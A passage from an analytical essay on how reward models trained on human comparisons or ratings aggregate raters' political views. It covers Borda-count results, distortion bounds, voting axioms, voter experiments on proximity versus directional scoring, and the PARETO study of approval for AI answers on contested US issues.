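| +0.5 | 60 | 60 | – | 100 | 73.3 |
| +1 | 60 | 30 | 0 | – | 30.0 |

The 70 in the second row is all the opponents plus half of the tied supporters. The last column is the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average share of wins against the others, and it ranks +0.5 first.

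Now let the same people rate the answers, giving each a score of −(v − c)². The averages are:

- for −0.5: −(0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0) = −0.60
- for 0: −(0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.25) = −0.25
- for +0.5: −(0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1) = −0.40
- for +1: −(0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 2.25) = −1.05

The balanced answer wins because it is the closest of the four to the mean ideal point, which is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1.

If these raters scored by direction instead, the supporters would rank the answers from +1 down to −0.5 and the opponents would rank them in reverse. The answer at +1 would win 60 per cent of its comparisons against each of the others, giving it a Borda count of 60. The answer at +0.5 would get (60 + 60 + 40)/3 = 53.3, the balanced answer (60 + 40 + 40)/3 = 46.7, and the answer at −0.5 would get 40. The average directional rating, 0.2c, is also highest for the answer at +1.

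So one pool of raters can produce three different winners: +1 if they score by direction, +0.5 if they score by proximity and compare answers, and 0, the balanced answer, if they score by proximity and rate answers. The two proximity results differ because comparisons ignore how strongly each rater prefers an answer. Supporters, who make up 60% of the pool, prefer +0.5 to the balanced answer by 0.25 points each, while opponents prefer the balanced answer by 0.75. The +0.5 answer therefore wins comparisons 60 to 40, but the balanced answer has the higher average rating because the opponents' preference contributes 0.30 points to the average and the supporters' only 0.15.

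A similar problem arises under the directional rule, where it can reverse the side the assistant takes. Suppose 60 per cent of raters are at +0.2 and 40 per cent are at −0.8, so a lukewarm majority favours licensing and a committed minority opposes it. The mean ideal point is −0.2, so averaged directional ratings reward the firmest answer against licensing, whereas comparisons reward the firmest answer for it.

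### Why comparisons produce a Borda count

These tables include the Borda count because Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model, trained on comparisons from a mixed pool of raters, ranks answers in exactly the order of their Borda counts. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the judgments but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the rater's mood, or the instructions the rater had in mind.

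Halpern and colleagues prove that the best-fitting reward model gives a higher reward to the answer with the higher observed average win rate. Slightly raising an answer's reward changes the training loss in proportion to the answer's predicted average win rate minus its observed one. At the best fit, this difference must be zero for every answer, so the two averages are equal. A higher reward always means a higher predicted average, so it also means a higher observed average.

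In the proximity example, the fitted rewards are about 0.78 for the answer at +0.5, 0.21 for the answer at 0, −0.33 for −0.5 and −0.67 for +1. These rewards predict that the answer at +0.5 beats the one at −0.5 in 75 per cent of comparisons (the true figure is 60), the one at 0 in 64 per cent (60) and the one at +1 in 81 per cent (100). All three predictions are wrong, but they add up to 220, the same total as the true figures.

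The theorem requires unlimited data and a reward model that is free to score each answer independently. Siththaranjan and colleagues also assume that developers draw pairs uniformly at random from all the answers. They add a small penalty on large rewards because otherwise the loss may have no minimum, for instance when one answer never loses a comparison. Halpern and colleagues allow some answers to appear more often than others, in which case the Borda count is an average weighted by how often each opponent appears.

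The ranking depends on which answers the developer included. Suppose the proximity raters also compare a fifth answer at −1.25, a very firm case against licensing. The supporters dislike it, but the opponents at −0.5 prefer it to +0.5, because it is 0.75 away from them and +0.5 is 1.0 away. Everyone prefers the balanced answer to it. The Borda counts of the top two answers are now 70 for +0.5 and 67.5 for the balanced answer. If the developer adds a paraphrase of the firm answer, also at −1.25, the counts become 68 and 74, and the balanced answer takes first place although no rater has changed their mind.

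Halpern and colleagues discuss this weakness as a lack of clone robustness. They report a proof by Procaccia and co-authors that standard reward learning is not robust to near-duplicate answers, and note that language models produce many of these. The proposed fix gives less weight to answers that have many others close to them. The developer must decide when two answers count as close, which on a contested issue could mean close in wording or in stance.

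Halpern and colleagues also say that the Borda count tends to favour broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones. This is true with proximity raters, where the answer at +1 comes last and the balanced answer easily beats the one at −0.5. It is not true with directional raters, who split into two camps with exactly opposite rankings. No answer in the middle can gain support from both camps, and the winner, at +1, is the answer that 40 per cent of the pool likes least. Whether comparison data produce compromise therefore depends on the raters' scoring rule as well as on the Borda count.

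### Strength of feeling

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that an answer's Borda count equals its average percentile in the raters' own rankings. Comparisons record only the order in which each rater ranks the answers, so someone who detests an answer can only put it last. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and would slightly rather hear about something else, but a minority needs the information to know whether college is affordable. The chatbot learns from comparisons to leave the grant out, although it would learn to mention it if trained on averaged ratings.

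The paper does show that comparisons and averages rank answers in the same order when individual raters' departures from the average score are independent across answers and have the same distribution for each answer. An answer's stance on a contested issue breaks that condition under both rules. A directional rater's departure from the average is 2(v − v̄)c, which is zero for a balanced answer and grows as the answer gets firmer. A proximity rater's departure contains the same term. The paper also proves that, in general, if raters choose without error, no method can recover the average ranking from comparisons alone, even with an unlimited number of them.

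Random error in raters' choices can help the data reflect how strongly they feel. Suppose each rater follows a Bradley-Terry formula based on their own scores, choosing A over B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−η × gap in score)), where a larger η means a more consistent rater. In the four-answer example with proximity scoring, at η = 4, a supporter at +0.5 chooses their own position over the balanced answer 73 per cent of the time, while an opponent chooses the balanced answer over +0.5 95 per cent of the time. The data now reflect the opponents' stronger preference, and the balanced answer has the highest Borda count, as well as the highest average rating. At η = 5, the supporters' figure rises to 78 per cent and +0.5 has the highest Borda count. A developer who screens out inconsistent raters could therefore change which stance the reward model favours.

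Raters who know how their comparisons are pooled can also exploit the process. It is well known that voters may gain by misreporting their preferences under a Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues infer that raters have the same incentive. In the example without errors, the opponents at −0.5 prefer the balanced answer to the winner at +0.5. If they all pretend to rank the answers 0, −0.5, +1, +0.5, the count for the balanced answer rises from 56.7 to 70 and the count for +0.5 falls from 73.3 to 60. The balanced answer then wins because they falsely claimed to like an uncompromising case for licensing more than a mild one. Raters who score answers could get a similar effect without lying, by giving extreme scores, but Siththaranjan and colleagues' point is that using comparisons doesn't prevent manipulation.

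### How much average satisfaction is lost

Comparisons can put the wrong answer first, and Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how bad the result can get using a quantity from voting theory called distortion. It is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the trained policy, for whichever possible pool of raters makes this ratio largest. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while a distortion of 5 means that for some pool, training achieves only a fifth of the average utility that was possible.

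They assume that every rater's utilities lie between 0 and 1, that each rater follows their own Bradley-Terry formula, and that the number of comparisons goes to infinity. They treat one prompt at a time, with a reward model free to give any answer any score. (They write β for the raters' consistency, the η of the previous paragraphs.)

Some loss is unavoidable. When each rater supplies a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

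(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η))/(1 − e^(−η))

which is close to 1 for very noisy raters and about η/2 for consistent ones. The proof imagines a small minority that values one particular answer at 1 and everything else at 0, alongside a majority that values all the *other* answers very slightly. One can choose the sizes of the two groups so that every comparison splits evenly. The data then look like pure indifference and nothing in them identifies the answer that the minority badly wants.

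Without a penalty for moving away from the base policy, RLHF always chooses the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the expression above, and at least about η for consistent raters. At η = 10, the minimum distortion any method can guarantee is about 5, and the upper bound for RLHF is about 25. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains directly on the comparisons without a reward model, achieves that minimum.

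When the assistant has to stay near its base policy, the guarantee for RLHF becomes much worse, and the distortion can grow exponentially with η. The example behind this result has three answers. Most raters like C best, get a little value from A and get none from B, while a tiny minority values only B. Nearly all the comparisons involve C. If the minority is the right size, B beats C slightly more often than A does, so the reward model scores B above A, although A is far better on average. This error matters because the base policy almost never writes C and the assistant has to stay close to it, so training chooses B over A.

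Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the earlier paper, answer it in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers that raters compare and the answers that the base policy writes. For a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards, they show that in a representative range of penalty strengths, distortion grows roughly as η × B, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. With no mismatch, it grows in proportion to η, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. The paper's lay summary calls the loss relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

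The two papers are compatible. Gölz and colleagues had explicitly left the matched case open, and their example of a bad outcome depends on the mismatch. The practical question is how often developers satisfy the matching condition. If raters compare fresh answers from the base policy, the distributions match by construction. If a developer reuses comparisons collected for an older model, or buys a set of deliberately provocative answers about gun control, the distributions may not match. The flip caused by the two answers at −1.25 is a small example of the same sensitivity to which answers are compared.

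Worst cases can also be far from typical ones. To apply the measure to the four-answer proximity example, we can rescale the scores so that the worst individual score is 0 and the best is 1. The balanced answer then has an average utility of 0.89 and the answer at +0.5 has 0.82, a ratio of 1.08. For the lukewarm majority and committed minority under directional scoring, with answers from −1 to +1, the firmest answer in favour averages 0.375 and the firmest answer against averages 0.625, a ratio of 1.67. Both ratios depend on where we set the zero, but neither is very large.

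Measuring distortion also means taking the raters' scores at face value. When 60 per cent of directional raters are at +0.5 and 40 per cent are at −0.5, the answer at +1 has the highest average score, so a method that selects it has no distortion. Anyone who objects to an assistant taking the firmest available position on gun licensing therefore needs a reason other than lost utility among raters.

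### Voting axioms

Pooling methods can also be judged by whether they respect basic principles of voting, such as Condorcet consistency. A Condorcet winner is an answer that beats every other answer in a head-to-head majority vote, and a method is Condorcet consistent if it always ranks such an answer first. The Borda count is not Condorcet consistent. In the example with two added answers at −1.25, the answer at +0.5 still beats each of the others by at least 60 to 40, but the balanced answer gets the highest reward.

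Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works so well in practice if it violates so many of these principles. They argue that it works because developers usually save money by having only one rater judge each pair, which makes every observed win rate 0 or 100 per cent. Assuming exactly one judgment for every pair of answers to a prompt, they prove that the reward model ranks a Condorcet winner first whenever there is one, and reproduces the full majority ranking if the majorities form a consistent order.

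That defence is weaker than it appears, because the "majority" for each pair is now one person. Suppose one proximity rater, chosen at random for each pair, judges the original four answers. The answer at +0.5, the Condorcet winner in the whole pool, then wins all three of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 1, or 36 per cent. The balanced answer does so 17 per cent of the time and the answer at −0.5 about 6 per cent. In the remaining 41 per cent, no answer wins all its comparisons. If a single rater ranks all four answers instead, the winner is that rater's favourite. The theorem guarantees that the reward model follows the recorded judgments, but those may be a poor sample of the pool.

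It also treats each prompt separately. A real reward model applies what it learns from one prompt to others, so training it on thousands of differently worded questions about licensing, each judged by a different rater, would in effect pool those raters' judgments again. The fitted rewards should then look more like the Borda count of the whole pool. This is an inference from how reward models generalise, and the paper doesn't test it. Xiao and colleagues describe the good behaviour as largely a by-product of the cost of labelling.

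Halpern and colleagues recommend that developers who can afford several raters per pair replace the individual votes with one majority label before training. The reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majorities they win. If every rater provides a complete ranking, the rule satisfies Condorcet consistency and the other principles in the paper. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects already reduce votes to majority labels.

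On a single contested issue, a Condorcet-consistent rule would select the answer at the median rater's ideal point if raters score by proximity. Such raters choose between two answers according to which side of the midpoint they are on, and at least half the pool is always on the median answer's side. Under directional scoring, the Condorcet winner is the firmest answer on whichever side has more raters, so Condorcet consistency doesn't prevent extremity. Majority labels may even add to it. If 51 per cent of directional raters favour licensing, the firmest pro-licensing answer wins every comparison in the training data, exactly as it would with 99 per cent.

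The theorems on Borda counts and Condorcet winners all assume that the reward model can score each answer independently. Halpern and colleagues describe what can happen when this assumption fails. Ge and co-authors proved that when the reward must be a linear function of fixed features, training can rank one answer above another even though every rater prefers the second.

A simple version of that failure can occur with stance. Suppose the reward model can represent only a straight line in c, and the proximity raters compare only the answers at −0.5, 0 and +0.5. In each comparison, 60 per cent choose the answer more favourable to licensing, so the fitted line slopes upwards. The model will then give an unseen answer at +1 a higher score than the one at +0.5, although every rater in the pool would choose the one at +0.5. A large language model can also represent curves, but these comparisons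 provide no evidence that the line should bend. Proximity raters can therefore train a directional reward if they never see answers firmer than the ones they want.

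## Tests of the two rules on voters

In 2008, Tomz and Van Houweling counted more than 50 peer-reviewed articles, with data from over 20 countries, that tried to determine which rule voters follow. For two decades the evidence came mostly from election surveys, which did not settle the question. Experiments with invented candidates have since favoured the proximity rule on most issues. Abortion is an exception, which makes it harder to apply these results to contested issues.

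### One Norwegian survey, two winners

The 1989 Norwegian Election Study asked people to place themselves and seven parties on several issue scales, and to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Macdonald, Rabinowitz and Listhaug concluded from these data that voters score parties by direction, while Westholm concluded from the same data that they score by proximity.

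Lewis and King reanalysed the survey to find out how this could happen. They began with the general formula, which gives separate weights to v², c² and 2vc, and used each respondent's own placement of the parties without adjustment. The directional rule requires the first two weights to be zero, and the proximity rule requires all three to be equal.

| Issue | Weight on 2vc | Weight on c² | Weight on v² | Best-liked party position |
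|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 0.24 | 0.28 | −0.08 | 0.9 × v |
| Agriculture | 0.22 | 0.28 | −0.03 | 0.8 × v |
| Immigration | 0.16 | 0.29 | −0.10 | 0.6 × v |
| Environment | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 1.8 × v |
| Left–right | 0.64 | 0.32 | −0.15 | 2.0 × v |
| Health | 0.23 | −0.23 | 0.04 | none |

Neither rule fits. The weight on v² is close to zero, which suits direction, but on five of the six issues there is a clear penalty for strength, which suits proximity. The last column divides the weight on 2vc by the weight on c² to show which party position a voter would like best. (Health has none, because its weight on c² is negative.) On alcohol it is about 0.9 times the voter's own position, almost pure proximity. On the general left–right scale it is twice the voter's own position. (These ratios follow from Lewis and King's estimates, but they don't calculate them.)

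The two camps got clearer results by correcting for different problems. Macdonald and colleagues were worried about projection, the tendency to assume that a party you like agrees with you. If a voter warms to a party because of its leader and then places it near their own views, the short distance is a result of the liking but looks like a cause, so the analysis overstates the effect of proximity. They therefore replaced each respondent's placement of a party with the average placement in the sample. They also gave each party its own constant, which absorbs the c² term. The directional rule then explained 36 per cent of the variation in ratings and the proximity rule 29 per cent.

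Westholm worried that a rating of 70 degrees may not mean the same thing to one person as to another. He thought the theories predicted only how one person compares several parties, so he gave each voter a separate constant, which absorbs the v² term. With these constants included, proximity explained 47 per cent of the variation and direction explained 43 per cent.

Each correction is defensible, and each removes the term that counted against its author's preferred rule. The party constants absorb the penalty on c², which was the evidence against direction, and the voter constants absorb the missing penalty on v², which was the evidence against proximity. With both corrections, only the 2vc term is left, and the two rules share it. Lewis and King found much the same in American surveys from 1972 to 1996, and concluded that data of this kind could not distinguish the rules.

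Projection seems to be real but fairly small. Amira (2018), in *Do People Contrast and Assimilate Candidate Ideology?*, used an experiment to make people like or dislike a fictitious candidate and then measured where they thought the candidate stood. People placed a liked candidate modestly closer to themselves and did not place a disliked one further away. But if voters really do see a party differently from one another, averaging their placements gives the wrong distance for most of them and makes proximity look weaker than it is.

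Expert placements avoid both problems. In *Reassessing Proximity Voting*, Joesten and Stone asked local experts to place candidates for the US House of Representatives and found that proximity voting was common, even among voters who didn't know where the candidates stood. Those voters couldn't have been comparing their distance from each candidate. Party loyalty may have led them to the nearer one, so a vote that fits the proximity rule doesn't show that the voter followed it.

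### Counting the votes that can decide

Later survey researchers looked at voters for whom the two rules predict different parties, instead of comparing the rules' overall fit. Fazekas and Méder (2013), in *Proximity and directional theory compared*, did this for 27 European countries, using average placements. The rules agreed on a first choice for about three-quarters of voters. Among the rest, proximity did clearly better in 16 of 28 party systems (Belgium counts as two), and direction did clearly better in four: Cyprus, Lithuania, Malta and Spain. In the other eight, the two rules did about equally well.

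Tiemann used respondents' own placements of the parties, in surveys from 53 countries, and also found proximity ahead. Of the voters whose choice fitted at least one rule, 35.8 per cent chose a party that only proximity predicted, 20.9 per cent one that only direction predicted, and 43.3 per cent one that both predicted. So proximity leads whichever way the analyst places the parties. Some of the elections with the most proximity voting, at around 60 per cent or more, were in Norway, where supporters of the directional rule had their best-known success.

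Directional voters in Tiemann's data tended to have less education and less political knowledge. The chance of a directional vote fell from almost 30 per cent for people with no formal education to under 20 per cent for university graduates. The clarity of a party's position mattered even more, with the chance rising from a little over 15 per cent where voters largely agreed on that position to almost 50 per cent where they disagreed most. Both studies also found more directional voting in polarised party systems, though Fazekas and Méder warn against treating this as strong evidence of how voters think. The big parties in such systems are often the extreme ones, so votes that look directional may have been cast for other reasons.

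These surveys rarely test the directional rule's boldest prediction, that people will reject a closer party because it is on the other side. Fazekas and Méder found the party positions needed for this test in only two countries, Italy and Malta, and only for voters just right of centre. Those voters overwhelmingly stayed on their own side, but this is weak evidence because the closer parties were small, with 6.5 and 0.6 per cent of the vote.

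Bølstad and Dinas's theory would explain such loyalty. They propose that voters first sort parties into sides and give those on their own side an extra reward, then use proximity mainly to choose among parties on the same side. A rater who judged answers this way might prefer a mild case for licensing to a firm one, but still prefer the firm one to an answer that leaned slightly against licensing.

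### Fitting the candidates to the voter

Lewis and King had asked for an experiment in which the researcher, not the respondent, sets the candidates' positions. Tomz and Van Houweling ran one between December 2005 and June 2006 on a nationally representative sample of American adults. Respondents first marked their own view of federal health care policy on a scale from −5 to +5. They then saw two candidates on the same scale, labelled only A and B, and said which they preferred on this issue. For example, a respondent at +2 might see candidates at +1 and +5. Under the proximity rule, this respondent would prefer the candidate at +1, while under the directional rule they would prefer the one at +5.

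The computer chose each pair of candidates according to the respondent's own position. The researchers calculated that with randomly placed candidates, only 3 per cent of cases would have helped to separate the three rules they were testing. (The third is discounting, in which voters expect a winner to move policy only part of the way.) They got 1,045 useful cases from 1,564 respondents, each of whom made one choice. With random placement, they would have needed more than 20,000 respondents to get as many.

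Respondents said where they thought current policy stood only after choosing, so that the question wouldn't prompt them to discount. The estimates then come from three groups:

- When all three rules favoured the same candidate, 15.52 per cent of 464 people chose the other one. This is the error rate.
- When only direction favoured the more extreme candidate, 25.67 per cent of 261 people chose that candidate.
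- When direction and discounting both did, 44.69 per cent of 320 people chose that candidate.

Some directional voters will also pick the closer candidate by mistake, so the directional share is (25.67 − 15.52)/(100 − 2 × 15.52), or 14.7 per cent. The extra choices in the third group give the share for discounting, (44.69 − 25.67)/(100 − 2 × 15.52), or 27.6 per cent. That leaves 57.7 per cent for proximity.

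The estimated directional share depends a good deal on how people are assumed to make mistakes. The main estimate of 14.7 per cent, which assumes that everyone errs at the same rate, is the highest. When Tomz and Van Houweling allowed more errors in close calls, the directional share fell to between 0.4 and 4.3 per cent, and the proximity share rose to between 63 and 71 per cent. When they assumed instead that some people choose at random and the rest never err, they estimated that 31 per cent choose at random, 40 per cent follow proximity, 19 per cent discounting and 10 per cent direction. The three rules rank in the same order under every assumption.

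A region of acceptability doesn't seem to have kept the researchers from detecting directional voters either. When they dropped every case with a candidate at −5 or +5, the pattern of choices barely changed.

The mix of rules did vary between groups:

| Group | Proximity | Discounting | Directional |
|---|---|---|---|
| College degree | 61.7% | 29.8% | 8.5% |
| No college degree | 54.9% | 26.5% | 18.6% |
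| Strong partisans | 52.8% | 22.0% | 25.2% |
| Independents and leaners | 58.2% | 38.9% | 2.9% |
| Strong ideologues | 63.9% | 18.6% | 17.5% |
| Ideological moderates | 51.2% | 37.9% | 10.9% |

The education result agrees with Tiemann's. The partisan result is more striking. A quarter of strong partisans voted directionally but almost no independents did, a larger gap than Tomz and Van Houweling had expected. For a developer, who the raters are could therefore matter as much as the population average.

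### Abortion and other issues

Ryan Claassen reported in *Ideology and Evaluation in an Experimental Setting* (2007) that, in his experiment, proximity mattered to people's evaluations of candidates and direction did not. In *Testing proximity versus directional voting using experiments* (2010), Paolino and Lacy randomly assigned people to see fictitious candidates whose positions they controlled, and found reasonably strong support for proximity and little for direction. Both studies concerned general ideology.

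Claassen's second experiment, in *Direction Versus Proximity* (2009), added two specific issues. People again behaved like proximity voters on ideology, and also on military spending, but like directional voters on abortion. Tomz and Van Houweling had suggested that directional voting might be more common on moral issues, which some people see as having just two sides, and less common on budgets, where many intermediate positions are available.

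The directional pattern was stronger among opponents of abortion, which Claassen thought was consistent with policy balancing, a form of discounting. Abortion was then legal throughout the United States, so opponents who expected any politician to shift the law only slightly had a reason to back someone more extreme than themselves. Balancing can explain why the pattern was stronger among opponents, but not why supporters of legal abortion, whose position was already law, also showed it.

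However, a later experiment in *It's My Party and I'll Vote How I Want to* (Knight, Li and Woodworth, 2017) found evidence of directional voting in two-candidate elections. The same person can also switch between the two rules. *Issue Voting with Hearts and Minds* (Thaler, 2015) links proximity to technical thinking and direction to emotional thinking, and finds that researchers can induce either. *Issue Scales, Information Cues, and the Proximity and Directional Models* (Kropko and Banda) finds that the way a candidate's position is described can prompt voters to use either rule.

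Most of these experiments present candidates as points on a line, which may itself encourage people to think about distance. Artiga González and Granic (2019), in *Spatial Voting Meets Spatial Policy Positions*, used text instead, so their study is the most similar of these to rating AI answers. They gave 401 Americans five policy statements from each of three candidates. The left-wing candidate, for example, made three left-wing statements, one neutral and one right-wing. Participants rated all three candidates, learned that their favourite had dropped out, and then chose between the other two. Between 70 and 79 per cent chose the candidate closer to them on economic policy, depending on the version of the experiment and the method of scoring the text.

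This result does little to distinguish the proximity rule from the directional rule, although the paper presents it as support for proximity. Under the paper's benchmark scoring method, the candidates stand at 3.23, 5 and 6.77 on a scale from 0 to 10, so the midpoints between pairs are about 4.1, 5 and 5.9. The two rules disagree only for voters between the neutral point, 5, and a pair's midpoint, and no whole number falls in any of those gaps. A voter who marked 4 or 6 would therefore make the same choices under either rule.

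The experiment's more useful finding is that ordinary readers can judge where a piece of writing stands. On average, participants placed the candidates within 0.34 points of the positions calculated from the text. The largest gap was for the centrist, whom they placed at 4.33, left of centre, although all five of the candidate's statements were neutral by design. Raters may likewise see a slant in an answer that its developer considers balanced.

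### From candidates to AI answers

Of these findings, discounting is the least likely to apply to raters. Kedar found that it depends on political institutions, and *Representation in Congressional Campaigns* traces it to the obstacles that elected officials face. Those obstacles do not arise for an AI answer, which informs or persuades someone. Without a reason to discount, Tomz and Van Houweling's discounters might well score by proximity, which would raise the proximity share to about 85 per cent.

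With that mix, and under the earlier assumptions about averaged ratings, the best-scoring answer would be only about 1.17 times as firm as the mean rater's ideal (1/0.853). If a quarter of the raters were directional, as among strong partisans, it would be 1.34 times as firm. Both figures are extrapolations from one experiment on health care. The directional share could be much larger on abortion, and the best-scoring answer could then be much firmer.

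One motive for directional voting may also be weaker for raters. According to directional theorists, voters favour intense candidates partly because they seem more reliable and more committed to the cause. Raters aren't choosing someone to hold office, so this reliability hardly matters to them. They can still feel the emotional pull of seeing their own side put forcefully, which is closer to what Thaler describes.

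Some of the measurement problems are easier to solve with raters than with voters. A rater who compares two answers to one prompt makes the within-person comparison Westholm wanted. His objection applies again if a developer averages scores from different people. Projection is again a problem if a researcher asks raters where an answer stands on the issue after they have said how much they like it. Having other people place the answers, as Joesten and Stone did with candidates, would be safer.

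The voter studies don't indicate how much raters value balance, because a centrist candidate offers a moderate policy, whereas a balanced answer may present both sides and recommend nothing.

Tomz and Van Houweling's method could easily miss a rater who wants balance. Suppose a rater's own view is +2, but they want assistants to stay at 0. They would choose an answer at +1 over one at +5, as a proximity rater would. They would also choose 0 over +2, but both rules, applied to the rater's own view, predict +2, so the method would record this choice as a mistake. If many raters wanted balance, the estimated error rate would rise and distort the estimated share of raters following each rule. A study of raters would do better to measure mistakes another way, such as by showing people the same pair twice.

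## Experiments in which people rate AI answers on political issues

In three recent American studies, people judged AI answers to political questions. None varied how firmly an answer took a side, so none can separate the effects of direction and proximity. The largest measures how much less people approve of a balanced answer than of one on their side, and how much further approval falls when an answer argues for the other side.

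### The PARETO study

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, collected 208,152 ratings from 7,434 people in the United States and released them as the PARETO dataset. They chose 20 issues on which Americans disagree about values, including abortion, deportation and gun control. For each issue, they picked one survey question that divides people into two sides. The gun control question is whether the government should impose stricter controls or protect broad Second Amendment rights.

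They then adapted ten prompts per issue, nearly all from real Reddit posts, ranging from strongly for the policy to strongly against it. Each prompt got eight answers of about 150 words, for 1,600 answers in all. Five were the default answers of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT also wrote an answer for the policy, one against it and a balanced one. For the one-sided answers, they told GPT to state the arguments as facts and leave out disclaimers. GPT made the balanced answer by condensing the two one-sided ones into paragraphs of equal length and adding a short opening and a neutral closing. The "for" paragraph came first in half of each issue's balanced answers.

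Each rater got four issues at random. For each issue, they stated which side they were on, read one answer without knowing which model had produced it, and rated their agreement with seven statements on a five-point scale. Five statements were about the answer: that the rater approved of it, that it was fair, that it was biased against their view, that it summarised the issue well and that it included their view. The other two were that the rater trusted the AI and that they would use it again. The researchers converted the scale to run from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree), and their main results use the approval statement.

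The raters in PARETO hadn't written the prompts, so when they gave a high score to an answer on their own side, they couldn't have been rewarding it for agreeing with something they had just typed. This removes one of the usual ways of confusing the effect of an answer's stance with the effect of sycophancy. No rater saw two answers to the same prompt, so PARETO contains ratings but no comparisons.

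### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues define neutrality by how much each side approves of an answer, not by anyone's reading of the text. Each possible answer to a prompt has an approval score from each of the two sides, s₁ and s₂. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer scores higher with one side and at least as high with the other. Along this frontier, more approval from one side means less from the other. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap |s₁ − s₂|. If the frontier is continuous and each side has some answer that it likes more than the other side does, exactly one answer on the frontier, the point of maximum equal approval, gets the same score from both sides.

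There were only eight kinds of answer, so the researchers chose the frontier answer whose two approval ratings were closest to equal. They also tried two other methods, measuring the gap between the ratings as a ratio and choosing the answer whose lower rating was highest. The balanced answer won on 60 per cent of issues by all three methods.

The frontier matters because both sides can rate a model's answers equally and still rate another model's higher. Grok's default answers averaged 0.60 with one side and 0.61 with the other, but Claude's default answers scored higher with both. Grok's averages were also close partly because partisan differences on individual issues offset each other. Liberals liked its answers more than conservatives did on abortion and affirmative action, while conservatives liked them more on deportation and taxing the wealthy.

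Stray and colleagues defend the definition mainly on practical grounds. They think neutrality is meant to keep both sides trusting the same source, so the test should be whether they do. One objection is that people may approve of answers that aren't true. They reply that people will mark down misleading arguments from the other side and weak ones from their own, which should push answers towards accuracy, but they leave that for others to test. Another objection is that treating two sides equally favours whichever already has more power. They answer that their definition gives the smaller side as much weight as the larger, which a simple average over raters would not.

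Proximity and directional scoring usually identify the same answer as neutral, meaning that both sides approve of it equally. With supporters at +1 and opponents at −1, that answer is at 0 under either rule. The rules disagree when one side is more committed. If the opponents are at −3 instead, proximity scoring gives equal approval where (1 − c)² = (−3 − c)², which is at c = −1, halfway between the two groups. Directional scoring gives equal approval where 2c = −6c, which is still at c = 0. A study that measured how strongly each side held its view could use this difference to test which rule fits the ratings better, but PARETO recorded only which side each rater was on.

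### What each side approved of

The table gives average approval over the 20 issues. "Conservative side" means people who took the more conservative position on that issue, whether or not they call themselves conservative. Most raters took a mix of liberal and conservative positions across their four issues.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues on which it came closest to maximum equal approval |
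|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative (GPT) | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Balanced (GPT) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Liberal (GPT) | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |

People gave the highest scores to answers that argued for their own side. Conservatives scored such an answer highest on 17 of the 20 issues, and liberals did so on 14. But each side scored the balanced answer only 0.06 lower, and the answer for the opposing side a further 0.21 below that. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides, and on school vouchers and hate speech the best answers reached 0.70 with both.

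Balanced answers did much worse on abortion. Among people who want abortion to be illegal in all or most cases, approval was 26 per cent lower for a balanced answer than for one on their own side. On shifting police funds to social services, the drop among liberals was 14 per cent. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to disapproval of including the other side at all, since every balanced answer gave each side one paragraph. Opponents of abortion also showed the strongest directional pattern in Claassen's voter experiment. That is suggestive, but either rule predicts a steep drop among people with strong views. The figures for single issues are also less precise than the averages, because each kind of answer got only about 186 readings per issue, divided between the two sides.

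Raters' preference for answers on their own side over balanced ones nearly disappeared when the statement was "This AI response is fair". Agreement was on average at most 2 per cent lower for a balanced answer, so people found a one-sided case for their own view about as fair as a two-sided answer. Stray and colleagues argue that all their statements measure one underlying attitude, because the responses correlate. The choice of statement still matters for training a reward model, since fairness ratings would favour one-sided answers far less.

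### Balance scores above the midpoint

For the conservative side, the two one-sided answers average (0.74 + 0.47)/2 = 0.605, and the balanced answer scores 0.68. For the liberal side, the midpoint is 0.615 and the balanced answer scores 0.69. So balance beats the midpoint by 0.075 with both groups. (Stray and colleagues don't make this calculation, but it follows from their averages.)

A purely directional rule doesn't predict this gap. Its score, α + βvc, is linear in c, so if the two one-sided answers are equally firm and the balanced answer is at the neutral point, the balanced answer should score exactly halfway between them. A penalty for strength, the c² term in the general formula, would lower the scores of both one-sided answers and produce the gap.

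The directional rule wouldn't fit these ratings even if the balanced answer weren't at the neutral point. Under the rule, each side's average approval is a linear function of the answer's position, c, so if you plot one side's approval against the other's, all the answers should fall on a single line, wherever the neutral point is. On the line through the two one-sided answers, the two approvals add up to 1.22. For the balanced answer they add up to 1.37. The totals for the default answers are 1.34 for Claude, 1.32 for GPT, 1.31 for Gemini, 1.29 for Llama and 1.21 for Grok, so only Grok's is close to the line. Some models may write better than others, but GPT wrote both one-sided answers as well as the balanced answer and its own default, and those last two are well above the line.

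### When a one-sided answer would win

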